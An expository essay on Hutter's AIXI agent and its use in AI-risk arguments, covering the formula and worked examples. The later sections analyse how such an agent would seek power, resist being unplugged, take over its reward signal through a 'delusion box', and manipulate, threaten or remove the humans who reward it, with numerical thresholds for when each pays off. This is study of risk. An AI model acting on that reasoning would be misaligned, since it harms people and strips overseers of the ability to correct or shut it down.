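# AIXI as a model of superintelligence in arguments about AI risk

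## What AIXI is and why it appears in arguments about AI risk

AIXI is a mathematical definition of an ideal agent that always takes the action with the highest expected reward, starting with almost no information about its world. The computer scientist Marcus Hutter introduced it in a report of March 2000, and the research programme that grew from it is called universal artificial intelligence, or universal AI. AIXI combines two older theories. Sequential decision theory identifies the best actions for an agent that already has the right probabilities for their outcomes. Solomonoff induction, which Ray Solomonoff published in 1964, predicts the next item in a sequence without advance knowledge of the process that generates it.

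No computer can run AIXI, but for more than twenty years people who argue about the dangers of advanced AI have treated it as a stand-in for a superintelligence, a machine far more capable than any person. Many of them belong to what is loosely called the alignment community, the researchers and writers who work on making advanced AI pursue the goals its makers intend. They are often active on the websites LessWrong and the Alignment Forum. How widely their conclusions apply depends on what AIXI's definition includes.

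### The loop and the formula

In Hutter's setting, an agent and an environment take turns. In each cycle the agent outputs an action, and the environment returns an observation and a numerical reward. The environment is whatever receives the actions and sends something back, such as a chess opponent or the whole physical world. *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Hutter, 2012) gives a limb movement as an example of an action and a camera image as an example of an observation. Rewards can be very sparse. In chess, for example, the agent could receive +1 for winning, −1 for losing, and 0 at every other moment. A policy is a rule that gives the agent's next action for every possible history, and the agent's task is to follow the policy that collects the most reward over its lifetime.

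An agent that knew the rules of its environment could in principle calculate the best policy, as one could solve chess by working through every line of play. AIXI does not know the rules, so Hutter had it treat every computable environment, meaning every environment that some computer program could simulate, as a hypothesis about where it might be. Each hypothesis gets a starting probability based on the length of its program. Under this weighting, called the universal prior, a program of ℓ bits gets weight 2^−ℓ, so each extra bit halves the weight.

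AIXI's predictor combines two old maxims: Epicurus advised keeping every theory that fits the observations, and Occam's razor favours the simplest. Catt (2022), in *On the Foundations of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, a doctoral thesis that Hutter supervised, illustrates them with the sequence 3, 1, 4, 1, 5, 9. The digits of π fit it, and so do the digits of the fraction 355/113. Both continue with 2, but the next digit is 6 in π and 9 in the fraction. The predictor keeps both hypotheses (and infinitely many others), gives more weight to those with shorter programs, and discards any that later digits contradict.

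With that in place the whole agent fits on one line. In cycle k, with a lifetime of m cycles, AIXI's action is

$$a_k := \arg\max_{a_k} \sum_{o_k r_k} \cdots \max_{a_m} \sum_{o_m r_m} [r_k + \cdots + r_m] \sum_{q:\,U(q,\,a_1 \ldots a_m)\,=\,o_1 r_1 \ldots o_m r_m} 2^{-\ell(q)}$$

The equation is easiest to read from right to left. Here q is a program, and U is a universal Turing machine, an idealized computer that can run any program. U(q, a₁…aₘ) is the string of observations and rewards that U outputs when it runs q on the actions a₁…aₘ. The condition under the last sum limits it to programs whose output matches the history so far and one imagined continuation of it. Adding up 2^−ℓ(q) over these programs gives the total weight of the environments that would produce that history and continuation.

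The square bracket holds the reward the agent would collect from now until the end of its life along that continuation. Each sum over o and r averages over what the environment might return, and each max picks the best action at that point. The maxima and sums alternate because the agent chooses each action only after seeing the result of the last one. The "arg max" at the far left means that the formula returns the best action rather than its value.

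AIXI learns without a separate learning rule, because any program that contradicts the history drops out of the last sum and the remaining programs carry relatively more weight.

The choice of how to weigh near rewards against distant ones is still open. The simple formula fixes a lifetime m and counts all rewards within it equally. Later versions often use a discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies a reward once for each step of delay. With a factor of 0.99, a reward a hundred steps away counts for about 0.37 of an immediate one. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report that Hutter co-authored, points out that no discounting scheme is uniquely right for a task without a fixed end, so someone has to pick one.

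### A worked example

Suppose there are only two possible environments. The program for the simpler one is 10 bits long and the program for the other is 12 bits long, so their weights are 1/1024 and 1/4096. The first weight is four times the second, so the probabilities are 0.8 and 0.2.

The agent has two possible actions. The safe one gives a reward of 0.5 in both environments. The risky one gives 1 in the simpler environment and 0 in the other, so its expected reward is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.8. The agent takes the risky action because 0.8 is higher than 0.5.

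Now let an observation arrive before the agent acts, one that had a probability of 0.1 in the simpler environment and 0.9 in the other. Multiplying gives 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08 and 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18, and dividing each by their total of 0.26 gives new weights of about 0.31 and 0.69. The risky action is now worth only 0.31 and the safe action wins with 0.5. (The formula above deals in deterministic programs, but it handles chance as well: one can treat a noisy environment as a bundle of deterministic ones, each with its own fixed set of coin flips. The observation knocks out nine-tenths of the simpler environment's bundle and only one-tenth of the other's.)

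The same example shows how AIXI comes to explore. Suppose the agent can take a free look before it acts. The look yields either the observation just described or its opposite, which has a probability of 0.9 in the simpler environment and 0.1 in the other. With probability 0.26, the look leads the agent to choose the safe action, for a reward of 0.5. With probability 0.74, it leaves the agent about 97% sure that it is in the simpler environment, where the risky action is rewarded. Looking before choosing has an expected reward of 0.26 × 0.5 + 0.74 × 0.97, or about 0.85, against 0.8 for acting at once. AIXI therefore looks first, without needing a bonus for curiosity. If looking reduced its reward by more than about 0.05, AIXI would take the risky action at once, and would get no reward if the simpler environment turned out to be the wrong one.

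### In what sense AIXI is optimal

People often describe AIXI as the most intelligent agent possible. More exactly, Genewein and colleagues state that no other agent has a higher expected reward averaged over all computable environments, weighted by the universal prior. This does not imply that AIXI does best in every individual environment.

No single policy can do as well in every environment as an agent that has been told which environment it is in. Hutter (2003) proves this in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* with a small example that has two possible environments. In one, taking action 0 first leads to a reward of 1 in every later cycle ("heaven"), and taking action 1 first leads to a reward of 0 in every later cycle ("hell"). In the other, the consequences are swapped. An agent that has been told which environment it is in collects the maximum reward. Any other agent has to choose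 blindly, and either action leads to hell in one of the two environments. AIXI is, however, Pareto optimal, which means that no other policy does at least as well in every environment and strictly better in at least one. This is a weak property, and Catt considers it too weak to be useful.

Solomonoff proved a much stronger result for pure prediction. If the shortest program that can simulate a source of bits is K bits long, then the expected sum of the squared differences between the predicted and true probabilities, over an infinite run of predictions, is at most about 0.35 × K. For a source with a 100-bit program, the expected total is below 35, so the errors must shrink toward zero.

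An agent gets no such guarantee, because its own actions decide which data it sees. Hutter noted in 2003 that the predictions become accurate for the actions the agent takes, but that to choose well it also needs accurate predictions for the actions it doesn't take. He still expected AIXI to learn, in the long run, to act optimally in every environment of relevance. Laurent Orseau showed in 2010 that in some computable environments it never does, and Jan Leike and Hutter then showed in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) that an unlucky choice of the machine U can make AIXI misbehave drastically. AIXI fails in these cases because it explores too little. If it expects exploring to reduce its total reward, it won't explore, and if that expectation is mistaken, it never finds out. Adding exploration from outside the formula can fix this, but the resulting agent is no longer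 AIXI.

The same average can also be used to score other agents. In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), Shane Legg and Hutter collected informal definitions of intelligence and summarized them as an ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. Their formal version, now usually called the Legg-Hutter measure, is Υ(π) = Σ 2^−K(μ) · V(π, μ), where π is the policy under test, the sum runs over all computable environments μ, K(μ) is the length of the shortest program for μ, and V(π, μ) is the reward that π can expect there. If the two environments in the worked example were the only ones, and their weights were rescaled to add up to 1, always playing safe would score 0.5 and always taking the risk would score 0.8. AIXI has the highest possible score by construction. The measure gives simple environments most of the weight, which is justified by appeal to Occam's razor. *A Decision Theoretic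 Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) accepts the link between intelligence and performance across many environments but rejects this justification. The scores also depend on U, and with a contrived machine AIXI itself can score close to the minimum. Because the measure, like AIXI, is incomputable, the practical test that Legg and Veness built in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) uses a sample of programs.

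### What no computer can do, and what AIXI cannot represent

AIXI is incomputable because the last sum in its formula runs over infinitely many programs, and no algorithm can decide for every program whether it will eventually print the required output. Running more programs for longer raises a lower bound on each weight, but there is no way to know how far the bound is from the true value. Hutter calls AIXI "limit-computable", meaning that a machine could produce a series of guesses at AIXI's next action that eventually settles, but nothing would signal that it had settled. Hutter also defined a computable variant, AIXItl, which considers only policies whose programs are at most l bits long and take at most t steps per cycle. He proved that it is superior, in a sense he defined precisely, to any other agent within the same bounds. Its computing time grows as t × 2^l, and for l = 100 the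 factor 2^l is about 10^30.

AIXI considers only computable hypotheses but is itself incomputable, so none of its hypotheses exactly describes a world that contains AIXI. Genewein and colleagues write that the agent cannot consider itself as embedded in its environment, or consider other AIXI agents there. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) extends the theory to address this, using a class of environments that can include other universal agents.

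Another limitation of AIXI is that Hutter modelled the agent as separate from its environment. In his long exposition, the two are Turing machines joined by two shared tapes. The agent writes its actions on one tape and reads observations and rewards from the other. Each machine also has a private work tape that the other cannot reach, so the environment can affect the agent's thinking only through observations and rewards. An agent modelled this way is called dualist or Cartesian, after Descartes' division of mind from matter. An embedded agent, by contrast, is a physical part of the world it acts in, as every real computer is.

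AIXI's incomputability and its dualism are independent limitations. A small computable program on Hutter's two tapes would still be a dualist agent, because the environment could not alter its work tape. This separation prompts the worry that an AIXI-like robot might drop an anvil on its own computer.

### Why writers on risk took it up

For most of AIXI's history, there was no capable general-purpose machine to study. In 2012, the best approximation of AIXI that Hutter could report was MC-AIXI-CTW, a program that had taught itself noughts and crosses, a simplified form of poker, and Pacman without being given the rules. People arguing about how a superintelligence would behave could either appeal to intuition or start from a definition of an extremely capable agent and work out what followed.

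Researchers who work on AIXI have themselves recommended it for this purpose. In the same overview, Hutter imagines a humanoid robot with AIXI for a brain, let loose in society, and lists questions about it, including whether it would drug itself by hacking its reward system and whether it would manipulate or threaten its teacher to get more reward. He offers brief guesses, for example that it probably would not drug itself, because an early death would reduce its total reward. He calls the subject essentially unexplored, but argues that a completely formal agent lets people state such questions mathematically and perhaps settle them. Catt argues more directly that people can use AIXI to model how a future general AI will act, even if they don't understand that AI's internal reasoning.

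How good a model AIXI is depends on what one takes it to be a model of. People arguing about AI risk use it in three ways and tend to switch between them, and even Catt's short introductory chapter contains all three. The switching matters because the same claim can mean something different in each use. One example is the claim that AIXI would seek power even at its creators' expense, whatever rewards they chose to give it, which Wyeth and Hutter (2025) consider arguable in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*.

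One way to use AIXI is as an upper limit on intelligence. Genewein and colleagues place it at the far end of a scale of intelligence, which better and better machines could approach but never reach. The theory then gives upper bounds, for instance on how much any learner can extract, on average, from a given amount of data. The claim about power applies only to the end point, and leaves open how a machine partway up the scale behaves and whether the machines people build are moving up it by the same route.

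AIXI can also stand for an idealized version of the reward-learning systems that companies train. Ebtekar and Cohen (2026), in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, justify this use with evidence that large neural networks favour simple explanations, as the universal prior does. This use turns the claim about power into a much more worrying prediction about trained systems. But the prediction also requires that a trained system choose its actions for the sake of reward, which a bias toward simplicity does not establish. Wyeth and Hutter themselves note that AIXI models only agents that maximize an external reward signal, while today's leading systems are pretrained mainly to predict the next piece of text, though reinforcement learning (training on reward) still plays an important part.

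Finally, AIXI can be a design that someone might try to approximate. Hutter (2009), in *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence*, offers the theory as a "gold standard" for people who build intelligent algorithms, and the central thesis of Catt's dissertation is that steadily better approximations will eventually produce general AI. An approximation has a reward channel and a planner that maximizes the reward it receives, so nobody has to argue that it resembles a reward maximizer. But it lacks the universal prior. MC-AIXI-CTW, for example, replaces the class of all computable environments with those in which the next observation depends only on the last few symbols of the history, and it samples possible futures instead of searching them all. A program that considers such a narrow range of environments can hardly form a plan against its designers. The claim about power would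 apply only to a far stronger approximation, and nobody has worked out how much stronger.

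## Would AIXI seek power?

The claim that AIXI would seek power applies a more general argument about machines with goals. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued that nearly any advanced AI system would try to keep itself running, protect its current goals and gather resources, whatever its designers had built it for. A machine that only maximizes the number of paperclips would avoid destruction, even without a fear of death, because it predicts that the world would contain fewer paperclips without it. Omohundro called these behaviors drives, which he defined as "tendencies which will be present unless explicitly counteracted".

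Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, turned this into the thesis of instrumental convergence. Some intermediate goals raise an agent's chance of success for a wide range of final goals and situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. The five he lists are survival, keeping one's final goals unchanged, better thinking, better technology and more resources. He notes that these goals have limits. For example, an agent with reliable advisers may not need much intelligence of its own, and one that arrives late may find that its competitors have already taken everything. But he concludes that even a superintelligence that only wanted to calculate the digits of π would, in many situations, have reason to acquire unlimited physical resources and remove threats to itself. This could put humans at risk, because they might be threats and their bodies are physical resources.

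The goals of acquiring resources and technology on the list apply directly to AIXI. Survival, stable goals and better thinking concern the agent's body and mind, which the environment cannot affect under AIXI's definition. A weaker form of the survival goal still applies, because AIXI can learn that certain events cut off its rewards and then avoid them.

AIXI's formula gives it a reason to seek resources, because adding an option to a "max" can never lower the result. An agent that can do more things with the world can therefore expect at least as much reward as before, and usually more, whether the rewards are for winning at chess or cleaning floors. Universal-AI researchers have since argued that the energy needed to protect a reward channel would by itself bring such an agent into competition with people. But extra control is guaranteed to help only if the agent gives up nothing to get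 it, and in practice it has to give up something.

### What control is worth to a patient agent

Suppose an agent earns a reward of 0.5 a step by doing what its designers want. It could instead spend ten steps earning nothing, and in return gain control that is worth 0.9 a step for ever. Let γ be its discount factor. Multiplying the discounted total by 1 − γ gives a normalized value, on which a steady 0.5 a step is worth exactly 0.5. The value of seizing control is then

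$$(1-\gamma)\sum_{t=10}^{\infty} \gamma^{t} \times 0.9 = 0.9\,\gamma^{10}$$

With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, the value of seizing control is about 0.81, compared with 0.5 for continuing to work, so the agent seizes control. With γ = 0.9, the value of seizing control falls to about 0.31, so the agent keeps working. The two choices are equally good at γ ≈ 0.943. In the simplest version of AIXI, which has a fixed lifetime and no discounting, seizing control is better if the agent has at least 23 steps left.

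A short horizon gives less protection than this suggests, because it only works while gaining control takes many steps. If the agent could win control in five steps instead of ten, the value of doing so at γ = 0.9 would rise to about 0.53, and even the impatient agent would seek it. A more capable agent would presumably need fewer steps. Discounting also doesn't stop an expansion that already gains more than it uses. Bostrom points out that an agent that discounts future resources also discounts what it will use to get them by the same factor, so it has no reason to stop later.

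If a failed attempt leaves the agent with no reward, then at γ = 0.99 it will try only if its chance of success is above about 61%. Greater patience lowers this threshold, but never below about 56%, which is 0.5 divided by 0.9. If the designers already gave the agent 0.9 a step, it would gain nothing by trying. So AIXI's definition implies that it seeks power whenever doing so has the higher expected reward, but not in every situation. The answer depends on the horizon, the reward it gives up, the odds and what it already has. BoMAI is a proposed relative of AIXI that its designers claim has no incentive to reach outside its box, and this claim depends partly on keeping the horizon short.

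### Would AIXI resist being unplugged?

In an online forum discussion in the early 2010s, a sceptic complained that nobody had proved mathematically that AIXI would do something evil, though people had had nine years to do so, and promised to take the subject more seriously if someone did. One reply was that such a proof would be difficult because it would need a formal definition of what people want, which is the unsolved part of the problem. Someone else sketched an argument that an AIXI that had taken over its own inputs to get the maximum reward would still build a rocket to deflect an asteroid heading for its hardware, since destruction would end the rewards. It would have the same reason to stop a human from unplugging it. Another participant objected that this was not a proof, because AIXI's formalism has no option for changing the machine it runs on.

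Whether AIXI would resist being unplugged is easier to settle than whether it would cause harm in general, because the question can be stated without defining what people want. Suppose AIXI has learned that people can cut its power, that every reward after that is 0, and that no reward is ever negative. Accepting shutdown is then worth 0, and resisting is worth more than 0 if there is any chance that it succeeds and leads to some reward, so AIXI resists. A bribe can change this only if the agent is impatient. Suppose the designers offer a final reward of 1 for accepting shutdown, and resistance has a 5% chance of letting the agent earn 0.5 per step forever. Resisting then has a normalized value of 0.025. The bribe is worth 0.01 at a discount factor of γ = 0.99, so the agent resists, and 0.1 at γ = 0.9, so it accepts.

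The proof is short because it relies on strong assumptions. Hutter assumed non-negative rewards, but *Computable Variants of AIXI which are More Powerful than AIXItl* (2018) drops that assumption on the ground that only AIXItl, the computable variant, requires it. If rewards can be negative, an AIXI that expects a run of negative ones could prefer to be unplugged. The assumption that unplugging leads to zero reward is harder to justify. AIXI would never have observed its own unplugging, so its prediction of what follows would depend on how the universal prior extends its past experience. The objector in the forum had therefore found a real gap. One can prove that AIXI resists unplugging if its model of the world contains a plug that affects its rewards, but not that it will come to have such a model.

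### What the power-seeking theorems assume

More general proofs came later, for agents simpler than AIXI. *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) models a universe divided into regions. At each step the agent acts in every region and can spend resources there, which may produce more resources to spend elsewhere. It picks the plan whose final state has the highest total value, summed over the regions. Benson-Tilsen and Soares then ask what happens to a region whose state doesn't matter to the agent, such as one where people live.

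Under their main theorem, every optimal plan interferes with that region if the agent can extract resources from it without a net loss and use them to reach a better outcome elsewhere than it otherwise could. If the agent cares about the region a little, this still holds as long as the gain elsewhere is larger than the most it could lose in the region.

In their example, the Bit Universe, each region is a row of bits, and the agent wants bits set to 1 in every region except one, to which it is indifferent. It can burn a bit, destroying it, to gain a unit of energy, or spend a unit to flip a bit. With three regions of four bits each, all set to 0, an agent that left alone the region it is indifferent to could at best burn four of the other eight bits to flip the remaining four, for a score of 4. If it also burned that whole region, it could score 6. An agent that cared about the region would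 still set its bits to 1 or burn them, whatever the inhabitants wanted. In this model, the agent trades with others only while trading yields more than taking their resources.

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power*, ask a different question: for how many possible goals would keeping one's options open be the best policy? They work with finite Markov decision processes. These are environments with a finite number of states, in which the next state depends only on the current state and the agent's action. They define the power of a state s as the average reward an optimal agent could expect from then on, leaving out the reward for s itself:

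$$\text{Power}(s,\gamma) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_R\left[V^*_R(s,\gamma) - R(s)\right]$$

Here R is a reward function, V* is the value of the best policy for it, and the expectation runs over a probability distribution on reward functions. The theorems compare states by shuffling the rewards among them. Suppose an agent can enter either a shutdown state, where it stays for ever, or a room with three states, where it can stay put or move freely between them. There are 24 ways to assign four different rewards to these four states. A very patient agent heads for the highest reward, which is in the room in 18 of the 24 assignments. Avoiding shutdown is therefore optimal for most arrangements of the same rewards, and the general theorem states this precisely for any discount factor.

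Turner and colleagues also conjecture, but do not prove, that with a discount factor close to 1, optimal policies tend to accumulate resources to the detriment of other agents. Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, later extended the shutdown results beyond finite Markov problems and optimal policies to any procedure whose choices depend on the expected utility of outcomes. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) uses this to predict that trained agents would tend to seek power for most reward functions insofar as they optimize the reward from their training, though whether they optimize it is open to dispute.

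### Do the theorems cover AIXI?

Neither result covers AIXI as it is defined. Benson-Tilsen and Soares give their agent full knowledge of how every region responds to every action, which they admit is close to assuming omniscience. AIXI starts out not knowing its environment, and it adds up rewards along the way instead of valuing only a final state. The Turner theorems assume a finite set of states that follow one another by fixed rules, while what happens in AIXI's environments can depend on the whole history. These theorems also compare many reward functions, but AIXI's only goal is to maximize the sum of the numbers that arrive on its reward channel, though its designers can vary how that channel connects to the world. The 2022 extension comes closer, since AIXI does choose by expected value, but the extension also works by varying the agent's goal.

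The theorems still bear on AIXI indirectly. The computable environments include Bit Universes and finite Markov problems, and if AIXI were in one of them and had learned its rules, it would make the same choices as the optimal agent. It might not learn the rules, though, because AIXI can stop exploring too early and might never discover available resources.

Like AIXI, Benson-Tilsen and Soares's agent is assumed to stand outside the world it acts in. They note that this makes self-preservation awkward to model. They suggest representing death as a state after which the agent's actions have no effect, but call this solution somewhat ad hoc.

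### Does universal AI maximize empowerment?

*Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment* (Hayashi and Takahashi, 2025) offers a more direct route from universal AI to power. Empowerment measures control, roughly how much an agent's actions can determine what it later observes. The paper connects it to Self-AIXI, a universal agent that predicts its own actions, which Elliot Catt, Hutter and others defined in 2023. "Variational" refers to approximating empowerment with a learned model. If the title were literally true of AIXI, control would be part of what AIXI pursues for its own sake, and there would be no need to argue that control is useful for its other goals.

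AIXI does not seek control in every environment. Suppose it has learned that there are two rooms. In one, eight buttons produce eight different observations, which gives it three bits of control, and each button yields a reward of 0.4 per step. In the other, its actions make no difference and it receives 0.6 per step. AIXI goes into the second room because its formula counts only reward. A result about Self-AIXI would carry over to AIXI only if gaining control also led to more reward. It often does, but this is the usual instrumental convergence argument, with the same conditions on how much reward the agent must give up to gain control and how far ahead it plans.

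### How much power, and at whose expense?

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, grants that power is useful for many goals but denies that this is enough to establish the argument's conclusion. He separates three claims that people often run together: that power would help a wide range of agents reach their goals, that a wide range of agents would in fact pursue it, and that they would pursue it so far that success would permanently disempower humanity. Only the last claim makes power-seeking an existential threat. He writes that money would help him with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law.

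This is a good objection to a general thesis about intelligent agents, but it is much weaker against AIXI, which cares only about reward. AIXI would rob the bank whenever the robbery had the higher expected reward. The objection still raises the question of how much control AIXI would seek, which its definition doesn't settle. The reward signal has a maximum, and an AIXI already close to it might gain very little from further control, or might still seek a lot of control to make the reward more secure.

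Thorstad's objections to the Turner theorems concern what can be concluded from counting rewards. He imagines replacing the single shutdown state with a "Dreamland", a large set of connected states that the agent can never leave. There it does nothing more dangerous than count sheep. If Dreamland had nine states, then in the small example above the highest of twelve shuffled rewards would be in Dreamland 9 times out of 12. By the logic of the theorems, most agents would go there, so adding a Dreamland would be an easy fix for the threat. If one replies that a sensible agent would value all the sheep-counting states about equally, then the number of states is not a good guide to behaviour, and shutdown is no less likely for being a single state.

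Thorstad also doubts that shuffled rewards reveal much about the agents people will build. Someone who values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100 could have had the two values swapped, but only in a very abstract sense. Upbringing makes the swap unlikely, and Thorstad expects training to do the same for capable AI systems. As evidence that current models understand such things, he reports that GPT-4o, asked to cure cancer as fast as possible, refused to infect everyone with tumours to speed up the research. A chatbot's answer to a hypothetical is weak evidence of what an agent able to act on it would do. But his logical point about shuffled rewards holds, so the case for a power-seeking AIXI should rest on comparisons like the one between 0.5 and 0.9 a step, which don't involve counting goals.

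### What if the agent's desires were random?

In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow accepts for the sake of argument that a superintelligence's desires are a random draw from all possible desires, and uses decision theory to work out what it would probably do. His agent may care about anything, including which action it takes. No possible world is more likely than any other to satisfy its desires, and how much it values one world is independent of how much it values another. In any single decision between two actions, the agent is therefore equally likely to prefer either one, so we can't predict that it will choose to acquire resources. With three or more options, each has at least some minimum chance of being preferred (25% if there are three).

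Three biases remain. On slightly stronger assumptions, the agent is somewhat more likely to choose actions that leave less to chance. In many decisions it is more likely to keep its desires than change them, as Bostrom expected. It also tends to favour actions that lead to further choices. If it can take one of ten prizes today or wait and choose from the other nine, it will probably wait. This last bias looks like power-seeking, but Gallow shows that it can work against survival. Suppose the agent can take a safe option that ends the game, or play a round of Russian roulette and face the same choice again if it lives. It is more likely to play, because more possible plans begin that way. He concludes that the thesis of instrumental convergence is "mostly false", and that the true parts do not make catastrophe the default outcome.

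Gallow shows that instrumental rationality alone yields little power-seeking, but the result depends on treating the value of each world as independent of the others. AIXI values worlds by their sums of rewards, so their values are not independent. At a discount factor of γ = 0.99, it assigns almost the same value to two futures that differ only after the thousandth step. If rewards are never negative, a future in which they continue is at least as good as the same future cut short. Suppose AIXI can play Russian roulette or take a safe option that gives the same reward as surviving the game. If death gives no reward, AIXI takes the safe option. Its tendency to seek power comes from a particular kind of goal, one that provides reward for as long as the agent can keep it going.

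### Would a truly intelligent agent reconsider its goal?

Other critics doubt that something as single-minded as AIXI deserves to be called superintelligent. The philosophers Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon argued in 2021 that the standard case for AI risk uses "intelligence" in two senses. The prediction that AI will escape human control is about general intelligence, which covers everything people can do with their minds. The claim that any level of intelligence can go with any goal is about instrumental intelligence, the ability to achieve whatever goal one has, for which they cite Legg and Hutter's definition. They argue that a machine that far exceeded people in every domain would also exceed them in ethical reasoning, so it would notice that killing everyone to make paperclips is wrong and would change its goal.

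Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, makes a related complaint that he calls the wise fool problem. He argues that writers on AI risk describe agents clever enough to defeat humanity, but model them with simple forms of reinforcement learning in which agents cannot respond to moral reasons.

Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, replies that reflecting on a goal requires a standard for judging it, and that the agent's only standard is its current goal. A paperclip maximizer considering whether to protect ecosystems instead would choose whichever goal led to more paperclips. It would change its goal only in unusual cases, for example if a stronger machine threatened to destroy its paperclips unless it did. Häggström accepts that his argument would fail if there were objective moral truths,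 any sufficiently intelligent agent could discover them, and knowing them compelled it to act on them. He is sceptical that all three conditions hold but doesn't rule it out.

AIXI's definition does not let it revise its goals in response to moral arguments. It could predict every moral argument a person might make, and would have to in order to deal with people well, but an argument or a newly discovered moral truth would affect its actions only by changing the rewards it expects. Müller and Cannon can correctly reply that AIXI is therefore not generally intelligent by their definition, but it would be no less able to obtain reward. Their reassurance applies only if the very capable machines people build can revise their goals. AIXItl, which is computable but far too slow to use, shows that this is not logically necessary.

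## Would AIXI take over its own reward signal?

People who want AIXI to work for them have to supply its rewards, usually pictured as someone pressing a button when the machine does well. One prediction is that AIXI would get rid of all the humans and put a brick on the button. A participant in an online discussion around 2011 had credited this prediction to Eliezer Yudkowsky, the writer on AI risk who founded LessWrong, but the discussion traced it to a talk by someone who used the name Roko. Yudkowsky had made the underlying argument earlier. According to a LessWrong wiki entry (2020), he argued that AIXI would find ways to control its reward channel, and so would not do what its users were trying to train it to do.

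Yudkowsky also wrote that Hutter, after talking to his colleagues, had come to agree that AIXI would kill its users and seize the button. When a reader asked Hutter about this, he denied saying it and said these were mainly open questions. Yudkowsky stood by his memory but acknowledged that it might be wrong. Hutter's published guess was still that AIXI would probably resist hacking its reward, just as most people avoid hard drugs.

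AIXI's formula gives it a direct reason to hold down its reward button with a brick. It would also have a reason to remove the humans if they were likely enough to take the brick off.

### Why the formula allows it

A reward in AIXI's formula is only a number. The designers may intend a 1 to mean that the floor is clean, but the formula doesn't include that meaning. If AIXI has learned that a brick on the button produces a 1 at every step, whatever the state of the floor, no plan can have a higher total reward than one that keeps the brick in place. Everitt and Hutter (2018), in *The Alignment Problem for Bayesian History-Based Reinforcement Learners*, call such a short circuit a rather extreme instance of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target.

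AIXI can have hypotheses about the button, the wire and the person who presses the button, because they all belong to its environment. Its dualism makes its own unplugging hard for it to foresee, but doesn't prevent it from taking over its reward signal. It would still have to discover that its rewards follow the button and not the floor, and a separate 2022 argument about ambiguous reward data addresses how it would do so.

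### The delusion box

In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), Ring and Orseau formalized the worry with a "delusion box" that sits between the world and the agent. At every step, the agent chooses both an ordinary action and a small program, which the box runs on the incoming observation before the agent receives it. The box initially passes everything through unchanged. Ring and Orseau assume that the agent has explored enough to think the box probably exists, and they offer "statements" and "arguments" in place of theorems and proofs. They then compare four agents that choose actions as AIXI does but value different things.

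The reward-seeking agent is AIXI, or a version of it with a different prior. It can program the box to replace every reward with a 1, the maximum. Let P be its probability that the box exists and r̄ the average reward it expects if the box exists and it leaves it alone. Using the box is worth at least P. Not using it is worth at most P × r̄ + (1 − P), so the agent will use the box at the latest when

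$$P > \frac{1}{2-\bar r}$$

With r̄ = 0.5 the threshold is about 67%, and with r̄ = 0.9 it is about 91%. These figures are cautious because they assume that, if the box isn't there, the agent gets nothing for trying to use it and a perfect reward for not trying. An agent that can test the box for one step needs far less confidence. Suppose it has 100 steps left and earns 0.9 a step by working, for a total of 90. Spending one step on the test gives it a total of 100 if the box works and 89.1 if it doesn't, so the test is worthwhile at any probability above about 8%.

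The goal-seeking agent gets a value of 1 when it reaches its goal, halved for each step it takes to get there. It has no reward signal to corrupt, but it judges whether it has reached the goal from its observations, so it can have the box produce the shortest series of observations that would count as success. If faking success takes one step and real success takes eleven, it will use the box once it assigns a probability above 2^−10, or about 0.1%, to the box existing.

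The prediction-seeking agent gets a value of 1 whenever it correctly predicts its next observation. It will program the box to output something trivial, such as an endless row of zeros, so that its predictions are always correct from then on. Ring and Orseau also explain why the agent would come to believe in the box early. The number of mistakes a universal predictor makes before it settles on an environment is roughly the length of that environment's program in bits. Together, the environments that contain a box have more weight than the agent's particular environment, so the agent makes fewer mistakes before it is convinced that there is a box than before it learns everything else about its world.

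The knowledge-seeking agent tries to rule out as many hypotheses about its environment as it can by a fixed future time. It can confirm that the box works by writing its own observations, but it can't learn from them which of the many worlds with a box it is in, so it keeps observing the real world. Ring and Orseau argue this for a version that already knows its environment and expect the learning version to behave similarly.

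They conclude that a knowledge-seeking agent may be the best basis for general AI. Their argument supports this only with regard to self-deception. An agent that seeks information has no more concern for people than one that seeks reward, and it might learn a great deal by experimenting on them.

### Changing the source of the reward

The delusion box changes the signal just before it reaches the agent. Dewey (2011), in *Learning What to Value*, considered the signal's source in the world. He argued that reinforcement learning in the real world can only produce agents whose goal is to maximize expected reward, and that because people don't have that goal, very intelligent agents of this kind will often act in ways that conflict with people's goals.

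Dewey argues that an AIXI-like agent will find and modify whatever part of its environment generates its rewards. If people hand out the rewards, the agent has a reason to replace them with a mechanism that gives rewards more reliably. The argument doesn't require a special device like the box, because every environment that gives rewards contains something that produces them. The argument also covers milder methods, such as manipulating or threatening the people who give the rewards. As with seeking power, AIXI would use these methods only if it expected them to bring more reward.

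### How this differs from addiction

In the 1950s, James Olds and Peter Milner put electrodes into the pleasure centres of rats' brains and let the rats switch on the current by pressing a lever. The rats pressed it so compulsively that they neglected to eat and sleep. Writers on AI say a machine is wireheading when it takes control of its own reward. The comparison with the rats makes the problem sound almost harmless, because it suggests that an addicted machine would neglect its work and eventually break down.

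Ring and Orseau point out that the reward-seeking agent can still see the world and reason about it after taking over its reward signal. Its reward is only one part of what it observes, so it can use the delusion box to fix that part at 1 and let everything else through unchanged. The goal-seeking and prediction-seeking agents are closer to human addicts, because they have to replace their observations with false ones and so blind themselves.

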